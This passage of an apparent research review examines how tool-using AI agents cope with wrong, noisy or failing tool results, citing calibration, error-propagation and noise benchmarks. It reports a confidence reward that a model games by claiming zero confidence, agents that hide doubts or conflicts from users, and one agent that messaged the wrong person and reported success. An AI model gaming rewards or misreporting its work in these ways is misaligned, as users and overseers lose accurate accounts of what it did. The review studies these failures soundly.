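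A fixed set of rules and two language models each labelled every run, and the majority label was used. The rules can mistake a paraphrase for an ignored result, and the two models together overruled them in 8.4% of judgements. Overall agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.53 for ignored results. Differences of one or two percentage points between models in that rate therefore mean little. Under the rules alone, the median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, excluding the Llama models. Soni suggests that share prices the models remember compete with the tool's figures. But the labels agreed least in finance, so part of the gap may come from labelling.

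A larger difficulty is that the benchmarks disagree about what counts as correct. Soni gives credit for following a tool that contradicts memory, while Yang and colleagues count the same behaviour as a failure. Both can be right, because an agent should accept a tool's figure over an outdated share price it remembers, but should not give up the fact that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. An agent that always called its tools when needed and copied the results would get a perfect score on Soni's 750 tasks and the worst possible score on Yang and colleagues' corrupted ones. To measure judgement, a test has to include both true and false results that contradict the agent's memory, and give the agent enough clues to tell them apart.

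### Confidence after a search and after a calculation

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether using tools disrupts calibration. They compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools it was only prompted to use, and with tools it was trained to use through reinforcement learning. To see how sure the model was of its mistakes, they averaged its confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

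Agents' confidence in wrong HotpotQA answers rose from 0.86 without tools to 0.91 with prompting to use search and 0.97 after training. On a set of competition mathematics problems, their confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.91 with prompting to use a code interpreter and 0.89 after training. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

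The explanation is plausible but unproven. The search questions tested facts and the code questions tested mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the difference. Confidence of 0.89 in wrong answers is still very high. A code tool can only lower confidence if its faults are visible. When Yang and colleagues silently corrupted the numbers, GPT-5.4-mini no longer gave the right answer to 49.1% of the questions it could answer correctly unaided.

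Training can improve calibration, but a poorly designed reward can also reduce accuracy. One scheme gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. An answer given with zero confidence therefore earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid any penalty for wrong answers by stating no confidence in them. Under this reward, the average gap between Qwen2.5-3B's confidence and accuracy on one set of factual questions shrank from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward in which every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. With this reward, accuracy rose slightly to 45.5%, but the gap shrank only to 0.30. They trained only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind leading agents.

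Users usually see only the final message, and agents seldom mention their doubts in it. When Yang and colleagues' agents adopted a corrupted search or code result, 4.2% of their final answers warned the user. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and smaller models. The agents mentioned conflicting answers most often in the first tenth of a run, and several did little to follow them up or acknowledge them at the end. Prompting the agents to be more open often produced more warnings but lowered accuracy.

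### What rational trust would take

How far an agent should believe a result depends on how reliable the tool is and how plausible the value is. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(correct | *v*) = *r* *g*(*v*) / [*r* *g*(*v*) + (1 − *r*) *b*(*v*)]

Here *v* is the value returned and *r* is the share of lookups that are correct. Before the lookup, *g*(*v*) is the probability that *v* is the true value, and *b*(*v*) is the probability that a faulty lookup would return *v*.

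Suppose the price lookup in the Lisbon hotel example is right 95% of the time. The agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the room costs about €120, and a 5% chance that a faulty lookup would return that price. If the lookup returns €120, the probability that it is correct is 0.095 / 0.0975, or about 97%. The agent thinks there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the room costs about €12, but a faulty lookup that drops a digit might still return that price 5% of the time. If the same tool returns €12, the probability that it is correct is therefore under 4%.

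Modern reasoning models can do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models invented protein-classification problems, along with the starting probabilities and the information needed to update them. Models without reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule, while reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. Long exchanges may be harder. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates drifted away from Bayes' rule as an interaction went on.

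A deployed agent also has to estimate *r*, which may never have been measured. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory system that updated by Bayes' rule scored 100 when it knew how reliable each source was, against 74.3 for a system that kept only the latest claim. When it treated all sources as equally reliable, it scored 67.1, against 73.5 for the simpler system. *Position* (2026) proposes learning reliability from experience by giving a source less weight as its errors add up.

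Agents barely use a reliability figure even when they receive one. Yang and colleagues attached a score to corrupted search results and told six models to take it into account. The models adopted the false answer in 71.5% of runs when the score was 0.10 and in 73.7% when it was 0.95. In the hotel example, lowering *r* from 0.95 to 0.10 would cut the probability that the €120 price is correct from 97% to 18%.

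The cost of a mistake then determines whether another check is worthwhile. If the room really costs €210 a night, a non-refundable booking for two nights costs the traveller €180 more than expected. At a 2.6% risk of error, the expected loss is about €4.60, far more than the price of another lookup. If the agent is only listing hotels, a mistake costs almost nothing, so the agent can skip the check. Current agents are not so selective. In Liu and colleagues' study, 11.8% of tool calls turned a wrong answer right, 9.9% turned a right answer wrong, and the rest did not immediately change whether the answer was right.

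A check also adds little evidence unless it is independent of the first lookup. After that lookup, the odds that €120 is correct are 38 to 1. If a second supplier with its own data and the same reliability also returns €120, the odds rise to more than 14,000 to 1, but they stay at 38 to 1 if the second supplier copies its prices from the first one's database.

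## How does one wrong result spread through a long task?

Suppose the search in the Lisbon example returns the right hotel's name with another hotel's identification number. The agent copies that number into the availability lookup, which correctly reports a free room at €130, and then into the booking, which succeeds. Every later tool works properly, but for the wrong hotel. The booking confirmation looks like further evidence that the number was right.

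A wrong result can also change which steps the agent takes next. If the search falsely reports that the hotel is full, the agent starts comparing other hotels and may never check the first one again, so it doesn't discover the error. The false report stays in the history, and the model may still treat it as fact much later.

Whether such an error ruins the task depends on how often the agent goes wrong and how often it finds its way back.

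### A simple model of error and repair

Let *c*ₜ be the chance that the agent is on track after *t* steps. At each step, an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability *e*, and an agent that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r*. Then

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ(1 − *e*) + (1 − *c*ₜ)*r*

If an agent starts on track, has a 5% chance of error per step and never repairs an error, its chance of being on track after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If it also has a 20% chance of repairing an error at each later step, the figure is 80%. Without repair, the chance of being on track keeps falling towards zero as the task gets longer. With repair, it levels off at *r* / (*e* + *r*), where *e* is the chance of error per step and *r* is the chance of repair, which gives 0.8 here. These values of *e* and *r* are illustrative, not measurements.

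*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows how much small differences in accuracy matter when errors are not repaired. A model that gets 95% of steps right has less than an even chance of a flawless run once the task reaches 14 steps. At 99%, the chance drops below even at 69 steps.

Their experiments also show that *e* can change during a task. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running sum as new words arrived. They then edited the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though an answer counted as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but models that reason before they answer were not affected. This is encouraging for newer agents, most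 of which reason, but the test covered errors in a model's own arithmetic, not false results from a tool.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring *e* and *r* in real work. The researchers collected 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models, and human annotators marked where the agents went wrong. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap would exist even if no error caused another, because agents make more errors throughout hard tasks.

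If the software-engineering figures are taken at face value, *e* is 0.03 and *r* is about 0.60, so the model predicts that about 95% of agents will be on track late in a run. But agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The gap arises because annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a step could count as correct while the damage from an earlier one remained. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was judged correct. For the model to predict success, *r* has to be the chance of getting back to a path that leads to the right result, which is much lower than the chance of taking one correct step.

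After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software-engineering tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks, even though the software agents failed to catch the error through their own reasoning in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher software success rate to the environment, where a failing test exposes a bug and a passing test confirms the fix. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

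Small models seem to repair few of their errors. According to a judge model used in *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later recovered from 18.7% of its wrong steps on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use. If the agent had ten further steps to repair each error, *r* would be about 0.02. With *e* at 0.05, the agent would then have a 45% chance of being on track after 20 steps, not much better than with no repair.

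In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the trouble built up gradually rather than starting with one decisive error. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes a similar drift, in which a tool call off the standard path to the solution makes the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too.

### The same calls after two histories

When a step fails after an earlier error in an ordinary run, the cause may be the error or the difficulty of the task. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* by testing models at the same points in the same tasks with different histories. One history contained only correct calls, and the other contained the model's own earlier calls, including its mistakes.

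Each task was a chain of one to eight tool calls. Each tool applied a hidden formula to a number, and the agent had to pass the result to one of the next tools, depending on whether it was odd or even. A wrong choice produced a wrong number, which went into the following call. The model made the original error, but it affected later calls just as a false value from a tool would.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all calls in a chain. The last column shows the simple model's results with *r* = 0 and *e* taken from the clean-history column.

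| Calls in the chain | Correct after a clean history (%) | Correct after the model's own history (%) | Predicted without repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 2 | 69.2 | 59.2 | 59 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 36.5 | 33 |
| 6 | 57.2 | 17.9 | 21 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 17.4 | 15 |

With a clean history, accuracy fell slowly as the chain grew because the context was longer, but it fell sharply when the model worked from its own history, mistakes included. In chains of six calls, earlier mistakes reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 69% relative to its accuracy with a clean history. Another small model, ALLaM-2-7B, lost 68%.

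Larger models made too few errors for a comparable test. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 calls after its own history. Llama-3.3-70B lost 19% in chains of six calls, but this result comes from only 12 tasks.

The measured figures for Llama-3.1-8B are close to the prediction without repair, but this doesn't show that the model never recovered from a mistake. Noorain and colleagues found that their scoring rule would have produced this pattern whether or not the models could recover.

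### How the scoring rule fixed the result

The researchers had hoped to estimate severity and recovery for each model. Severity is the proportion by which an earlier error lowers the chance that the next call is correct. Recovery, like *r* above, is the chance of getting back on track. They counted an argument as correct only if it matched the value in a fixed reference solution.

Suppose the reference solution produces 412 at the first call and 9,031 at the second. An agent that picks the wrong first tool might get 95 instead. It can pass 95 on accurately and choose the right tool for an odd number, but it will then receive the hidden formula's output for 95. The agent never sees the formula, so it could reach 9,031 only by luck, and the scorer marks its later calls wrong even if it makes no further mistakes.

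After an error, none of 869 calls matched the reference, and there were no returns to it in 580 opportunities. Chance alone would have produced about 0.006 returns. A model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have scored the same as one that never did. The scoring rule set severity to exactly 1 and made recovery impossible to observe. When the researchers fitted a statistical model anyway, it estimated severity at 0.92 and 0.73, and the standard diagnostic checks showed no sign of a problem.

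Noorain and colleagues then rescored the saved answers, giving credit to any call that continued correctly from the number the agent actually had. Severity fell to 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 for ALLaM-2-7B, with wide margins of error. So most of the collapse came from agents that continued correctly from a wrong number, and a smaller part came from agents that worked less well after a mistake.

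The new rule gives an agent credit for continuing from a wrong number. This helps researchers test whether errors impair the agent's later work, but it doesn't measure whether the result is useful, since a flawless booking at the wrong hotel doesn't help a traveller. It also doesn't measure whether the agent can repair an error. A test of repair has to give the agent another way to find the right value.

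### Blocked tools in a large library

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that always leaves such a route open. Each of its 327 retail tasks needs at least five tool calls, and later calls use values from earlier ones. For example, an agent might look up an order from a customer's ID, then the return request for that order, and then the status of the refund. The agent finds tools by searching a library of 1,665. Only 185 of these work properly. Another 925 are unreliable variants with descriptions that mention their faults, and the other 555 are replacements that appear only when the benchmark blocks a working tool.

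There are three kinds of replacement:

- Explicit failures, such as the message "endpoint unavailable".
- Implicit failures, here always impossible values, such as a refund status of "tuna".
- Misleading tools, which do a related but different job, such as reporting the status of an order instead of a refund, and have descriptions that say so.

Without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2%, GPT-5.4 51.9% and Llama-3.3-70B 19.0%. The other five models solved 3% or less. GPT-5.4's score fell to around 30% when blocking left about one working path to the answer, and to 11.36% when the only path left was the longest one. The long detour therefore accounts for roughly the last 20 points of the drop, and faulty tools for the rest.

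All four models that Liu and colleagues tested with one kind of replacement at a time were least accurate with implicit (silent) failures, probably because agents build on the false values. The benchmark rejects any call that uses a value from an unreliable tool. Rejected calls made up an average of 11.99% of all tool calls with implicit failures, 9.67% with explicit ones and 9.89% with misleading tools.

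The gap between implicit and explicit failures is 2.3 percentage points, or about one call in 43, which on its own is weak evidence that silent failures spread further. Error messages contain no value to reuse, so most of the 9.67% probably comes from the 925 unreliable tools that are in the library whether or not blocking is on. Even without blocking, the 95% confidence interval for a single model's rejection rate averaged about one percentage point either way.

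A more direct measure shows a much larger difference. Liu and colleagues tracked what four agents did after calling a faulty replacement. The agents passed the value from an implicit failure on to a later call in 42.2% of cases, but never passed on an error message. For implicit failures, the rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. The rejection rate understates the difference because it divides by all tool calls, most of which don't involve a faulty replacement.

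These values were also absurd enough for a careful agent to notice, so plausible ones might spread even more. The benchmark rejects calls that use bad values, which stops an error before other tools can return accurate results about the wrong order or customer. It therefore measures how often agents try to use a false value, but not how far the error would spread if those calls were accepted.

Most failures came after partial progress. Liu and colleagues counted a call as progress if it produced a new value that some valid path needed. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made a useless call and never progressed again. In 78.0% of cases where an agent made a useless call in a failed run, it had already found a tool that would have helped. These figures come from runs without blocking, so they mostly describe agents that struggle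 with a large tool library, not agents misled by a false result.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 ended 77.3% of its failures by stating that it could not find the answer, although it had been told that every task was solvable. Llama-3.3-70B gave an unsupported value in 81.7% of its failures, which is worse for a user who acts on the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without result in 90.8% of its failures. The researchers also told agents to keep exploring each time they were about to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points.

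### One false result among honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports more hopeful findings. The researchers took runs in which ReAct agents had answered HotpotQA questions correctly and replaced one tool result on which the answer depended. They then let the agent continue, leaving later tool results unaltered. They did this 3,175 times with three models and six types of alteration.

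The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of judged runs. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71% to 78%. But in 54.8% of runs, the agent got the answer right without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when fluent text was false.

An agent may give the right answer without commenting on a false tool result. It may have noticed the conflict and not mentioned it, found the answer in a later passage, or known it all along. In each case, the user does not learn that the tool returned something false, and the false statement stays uncorrected in the history, where it could still mislead the agent if the task continued.

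Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from a single bad observation in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in ALFWorld. A quarter of the way through each task, the researchers altered one observation but left the game itself unchanged. The agent completed 81.3% of 75 tasks when nothing was altered, 72.0% when the observation was missing, 68.0% when it was one action out of date, and 60.0% when it was two actions out of date. An outdated observation therefore did more harm than a missing one, and lowered the completion rate by up to 21 percentage points even though everything after it was accurate.

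### Why the results differ

PlanBench-XL and *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* both tested Llama-3.3-70B. The model solved 19% of the retail tasks when nothing was blocked, but recovered from a false result in more than 70% of the HotpotQA runs. Since the model was the same, the difference must come largely from the tests.

HotpotQA gives an agent several ways to recover from a wrong result. The agent can reword its search, every later result is genuine, and the model may already know the answer. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4o agent likewise mostly withstood one bad result but not repeated ones. In PlanBench-XL, the values exist only in the benchmark's database, a blocked tool stays blocked for the whole task, and often only one path remains. An agent's repair rate *r* thus depends on the task as much as on the model, so a rate measured on one kind of task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

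The studies also started from different runs. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* used only runs that had originally succeeded, which favours questions the model finds easy. Xiao and colleagues kept the tasks their agent failed even with correct observations, which is one reason their success rates are lower. PlanBench-XL's analysis of partial progress covers only failed runs. Across the four models analysed, 3.0% of these failures involved an agent that got back on a useful path and then failed anyway. This count leaves out agents that recovered fully and solved their tasks, so 3.0% is not the overall recovery rate.

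### Why repair often fails

An agent can have the evidence it needs to correct an error and still not use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents answering research questions. In the runs whose length could be compared, the original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample excludes runs in which an agent used the evidence and succeeded, so agents in general may ignore contradictions less often.

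Only 10 of the 95 runs went wrong because an agent misread or overlooked an observation. These failures took the longest to become visible, with a median of 8.5 steps, compared with 6 for wrong decisions and 5 for invented facts. With so few cases, the order could easily change in a larger sample.

Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of the runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the problem came back in another form. In the Lisbon example, an agent that finds the price suspicious might switch to another booking site but still search with the wrong hotel number.

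Looking at the environment again can also do harm, although it seems a safer response. Xiao and colleagues ran each task twice from the same point, once with an extra "look" command and once without. Among 106 tasks in which the agent had seen an observation two actions out of date, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observation had been correct, the extra look rescued 2 tasks and spoiled 6. The simple model leaves out this harm because it assumes that an attempt at repair never puts an agent off track.

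In a separate group of 67 tasks, the extra look rescued ten. Eight of those ten still succeeded when the researchers ran the same command but hid its result from the agent, so the fresh information was not the main reason the extra look helped. Perhaps any change to the history is sometimes enough to break an unproductive pattern.

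## How much does ordinary noise lower performance?

The experiments described so far mostly planted one chosen fault and followed its effects. Other benchmarks add a mixture of everyday faults to a set of tasks and measure how far agents' scores fall. The reported falls range from a few to about 50 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from how severe the faults are and what the agent can do about them, so no single figure describes the effect of ordinary noise.

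### Five kinds of tool noise

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, searched large logs of conversations between users and agents for faults that were common and damaging. Using manual labels and frequency counts, they identified five kinds of user noise, such as vague or contradictory instructions, and five kinds of tool noise. The table illustrates the tool noise with a lookup of a passenger's baggage allowance. Its last column gives GPT-5.2's success rate on a separate set of retail customer-service tasks.

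| Tool result | What the baggage lookup returns | GPT-5.2 on retail tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Economy, one bag | 73.2 |
| Execution failure | "Service unavailable" (code 503) | 34.8 |
| Incomplete | One bag, but no cabin class | 40.8 |
| Erroneous | First class, three bags | 49.9 |
| Misleading | One bag, with a note that passengers often bring extra bags free | 54.5 |
| Redundant | One bag, among timestamps and log numbers | 66.7 |

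Execution failures lowered the average score the most overall, to 0.31. In PlanBench-XL, silent faults were worse than error messages, but its faulty tools withheld the same information either way. The types of noise in this table remove different amounts of information. A failed call returns nothing, while the misleading result still contains the right number of bags. The ranking therefore reflects how much information each fault removes as well as how well agents cope with it.

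The kind of noise that hurts most also depends on the task. When agents handled in-store purchases, incomplete results hurt most models more than failures did, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 59.0% to 13.0%. The detailed results appear to contain copying errors, so the broad patterns are more trustworthy than any single score. On one set of search questions, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two much newer DeepSeek models have identical scores in all six conditions.

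### Noise tuned to do harm

A second language model, the generator, writes the noise. It receives a user message or a tool result *x* and returns an altered version, following a system prompt θ. Wang and colleagues left the generator's weights alone and searched for the most harmful prompt:

θ* = arg max *L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), provided the task stays solvable

Here *G* is the generator, *A* is a strong reference agent (the researchers suggest OpenAI's o3), and *L* is the performance that agent loses. They repeatedly revised the prompt to increase this loss, then used the final version for every model so that all faced the same noise. Although the noise was tuned on o3, o3 lost the smallest share of its score under tool noise on the main customer-service benchmark, so the harm does not come merely from o3's own weaknesses.

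The benchmark also has a strict definition of success:

*S* = *c* × *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ

The value *c* is 1 if the final outcome is correct and 0 otherwise. Each *v* is 1 if the agent's behaviour at that step was valid and 0 if noise misled it. A single 0 makes the whole product 0. The rule excludes lucky successes, but it also fails an agent that follows a bad result for one step, notices the mistake and completes the task. Clean runs contain no noise, so the rule can lower only the scores of noisy runs, and some of the measured loss may come from agents that recovered.

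### What the models lost

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, some both with and without written reasoning. They used a quarter of the tasks in τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and a quarter of those in VitaBench, which covers errands such as ordering a delivery. They added 500 search questions and ran each task four times.

Scores fell by an average of 20.8% across user noise and tool noise. This is a relative drop, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 would count as 20%. On τ²-Bench, the average loss was about 35% from tool noise and 11% from user noise, based on the published scores. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.61 with tool noise and to 0.72 with user noise.

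The researchers suggest a model can use general knowledge to work out what a badly worded request means, but not what a database contains. That is plausible, but they also say the simulated user was hard to control, so the user noise may have been weaker.

The team also injected noise early, midway or late in a task, and most models did worst when it came midway. They attribute this to agents being cautious at first and having few choices left near the end, but acting confidently in the middle on what they have gathered. They did not test this against a simpler possibility, that the middle calls supply more of the facts a task needs.

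They also measured entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Each *p* is the probability of one possible word, and *H* is zero when the model is certain. In 50 sampled trajectories from six kinds of task, entropy fell as clean runs progressed. User noise raised it at the first step, while tool noise kept it fairly high from the middle of the run to the end. This is consistent with an agent that cannot decide what is true, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is a correlation and shows little about what causes the failures.

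### Did reasoning protect the agents?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models were less robust than other models in most scenarios. Their main table supports the first claim better than the second. Under tool noise, reasoning models lost an average of 31% on τ²-Bench and 21% on VitaBench, compared with 38% and 26% for the other models. They lost more than the other models only in search, 22% against 17%.

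These groups contain different models, so it is fairer to compare the same model with and without reasoning. Eight models have both results. On τ²-Bench, six of the eight lost a smaller share of their score with reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without. Noise still lowered the scores of agents that used reasoning, but these results do not show that reasoning generally made agents more fragile.

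The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found that models often mistook noise for an important signal and built an elaborate argument around it. They think this happens because models are trained on carefully cleaned data and so are not used to irrelevant or false material. They did not test this hypothesis by training matching models on clean and noisy data.

### From a stress test to an expected loss

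Testing with noise tuned to do harm shows how badly an agent can be affected, but not how much a typical user would lose, which also depends on how many tasks involve such noise. If only one task in ten did, GPT-5.2's expected score on τ²-Bench would be 0.79, close to its clean score. The researchers used logs to decide which kinds of noise to include, but the benchmark does not reproduce how often each kind occurs or how severe it usually is. Three other benchmarks differ in how often noise occurs and how severe it is.

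### Faults with a way out

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built ToolBench-X, whose 1,106 tasks each contain one of five hazards:

- The tool no longer matches its documentation.
- The call's arguments get lost or altered on the way to the tool.
- The tool crashes or times out.
- The answer arrives in an unexpected format.
- Several sources conflict or are incomplete.

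Every task has at least one way to reach the right answer, such as retrying or checking another source. The researchers automatically ran the clean solution and the intended recovery, and human reviewers then checked the tasks.

The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.0% and Kimi-K2.6 21.2%. Models did best with unexpected formats, averaging 58%, and worst with damaged arguments, averaging 26%. The researchers also ran five models on 200 of the tasks with clean tools, to check whether the tasks were simply hard. Accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher.

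When an agent failed, Tian and colleagues then gave it either a short description of what was wrong with the tools or ten more rounds without a description. The description raised overall accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while the extra rounds raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for instance, reached 84.0% with the description and 52.0% with the extra rounds. They conclude that agents mostly fail to diagnose the hazard and can often recover once they know what it is.

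The hints had a large effect, but this may partly be because agents without a hint were told to retry a failed tool at most once. If a timeout lasted for two calls, an agent that followed this instruction could not use its extra rounds to wait it out, even if it had diagnosed the problem correctly.

### Sponsored results and awkward documentation

*Beyond Function Calling* puts a hazard in every task, while *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) focuses on ordinary inconveniences. Its benchmark, WildAGTEval, has 86 functions, 300 conversations and eight types of complication. Four are in the documentation, including unusual format rules and confusingly similar function names. The other four are in the results, which may contain notices, sponsored entries, errors that hint at a workaround, or cryptic system errors.

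The researchers isolated each complication by giving each model a correct history and checking its next call. Across ten models and four of the complications, average accuracy fell from 61.9% to 55.2% when a complication was added. Irrelevant information lowered accuracy the most, from 59.8% to 47.0%.

The paper reports these falls as 12.0% and 27.3%, apparently dividing the loss by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual and as *AgentNoiseBench* does, gives about 11% and 21%. When complications accumulated over a conversation, the reported loss averaged 34.3% and reached 63.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the paper calculated these figures the same way, dividing by the original score would give about 26% and 39%.

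Irrelevant information probably does more harm when it looks like an answer. Sponsored entries do, but the timestamps and log numbers in redundant results do not, which would explain why redundant results were the mildest noise for GPT-5.2 in the table above. In one WildAGTEval conversation, the user asked for quick recipes and then for more detail on the fifth and seventh. The agent had listed suitable recipes, but it fetched two sponsored ones instead.

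Sponsored and other irrelevant content reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 13% with reasoning and by 21% without it. Models with reasoning also responded better to errors, according to a judge model. But errors sometimes led agents to change the task. In one case, a user asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged them, and the message lookup failed with a hint that only recent history was available. The agent texted the first person in the contact list instead of requesting fewer messages, and reported success.

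### Deliberate breakage

Software companies have long broken parts of their own systems on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working, a practice called chaos engineering that Netflix popularized with a program named Chaos Monkey. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies it to agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, using 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The benchmark also varies the wording of requests and repeats each run to check consistency.

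In the main fault setting, about one tool call in six went wrong. Agents still completed 98.75% of runs when the only faults were timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses, 96.25% with a mixture of faults and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta identifies rate limits as the most damaging fault, but each figure comes from 80 runs, and agents failed only four more runs with rate limits than with timeouts. In another comparison from the same study, faults lowered performance by 7.5% for plain ReAct agents and 10.0% for Reflexion agents, which also write critiques of their own failures.

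These losses are small largely because the test's tasks are short, averaging two to five tool calls, and many of its faults disappear on a retry. In ToolBench-X, by contrast, every task contains a hazard, and many hazards require the agent to interpret or reconcile information. The choice of models can't explain the difference, since GPT-4o solved only 35.9% of the tasks in ToolBench-X.

A program that follows fixed rules can also recover from faults more often without completing more tasks. Sigdel and Baral (2026) built *ToolMisuseBench*, a set of 6,800 tasks whose faults replay exactly, which makes it easier to compare two versions of an agent. They tested three simple rule-based programs, not language models. Two could repair bad arguments and recovered in about half of the tasks with timeouts. The third never recovered, yet each of the three completed 25% of tasks overall. None completed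 a task with a rate limit or an authorization fault.

### How often do deployed tools fail?

Public data on real use are scarce, and each source counts something different. Aident AI's *What 4,187 Production AI Agent Tool Calls Reveal* gives figures from a company that connects agents to outside services. Over 13 days in August 2026, 910 of 4,187 actions (21.7%) failed. The company classed 770 of the failures only as "action errors", which could include anything from a lost connection to a bad argument. Another 131 occurred because the user had run out of credits, had not connected the service or had not approved a risky action, and retrying cannot fix these problems.

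Failure rates also depend on the tool and on the model that calls it. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's tool calls returned an error, compared with 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models' terminal commands failed 11.0% of the time, and file operations 0.3%. The agents' own commands, rather than unreliable services, therefore probably caused many of these errors.

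Even a low failure rate adds up over several calls. If 2.3% of calls fail independently, 11% of tasks with five calls will have at least one failure. If 21.7% fail, 71% of those tasks will. The true share at Aident AI is probably lower, because failures seem to cluster. The daily success rate ranged from 52.2% to 94.5%, although the worst days also had fewer calls.

These counts miss silent faults, which produce no reported error. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured one kind by checking whether commands reached their programs unchanged. Of 47,828 commands that coding agents had issued in real work on Windows computers, about a quarter were at risk of being altered, for instance because they contained code or backslashes. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the at-risk commands it handled. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without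 any reported error in 80.7% of cases.

This kind of fault can also make a model look worse than it is. When Yang and colleagues had failures judged from the agents' trajectories alone, 95.1% were attributed to the model. But the software between the model and the program caused more than half of the failures. The data come from six developers at one company, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

Tools also change or disappear. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry of Model Context Protocol tool servers. Of the servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 servers on the open internet (42%) were unreachable about three days after an earlier check. Many were probably short-lived deployments that few people used, so agents are likely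 to encounter unreachable servers much less often than this figure suggests.

The scaffold determines how many of these faults reach the model. For example, Google's agent toolkit has an optional plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with guidance, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026). If a call fails 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, only 0.16% of calls would still fail after three retries. During an hour-long outage, nearly all calls would still fail despite the retries.

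## Can agents detect a faulty tool and find another way?

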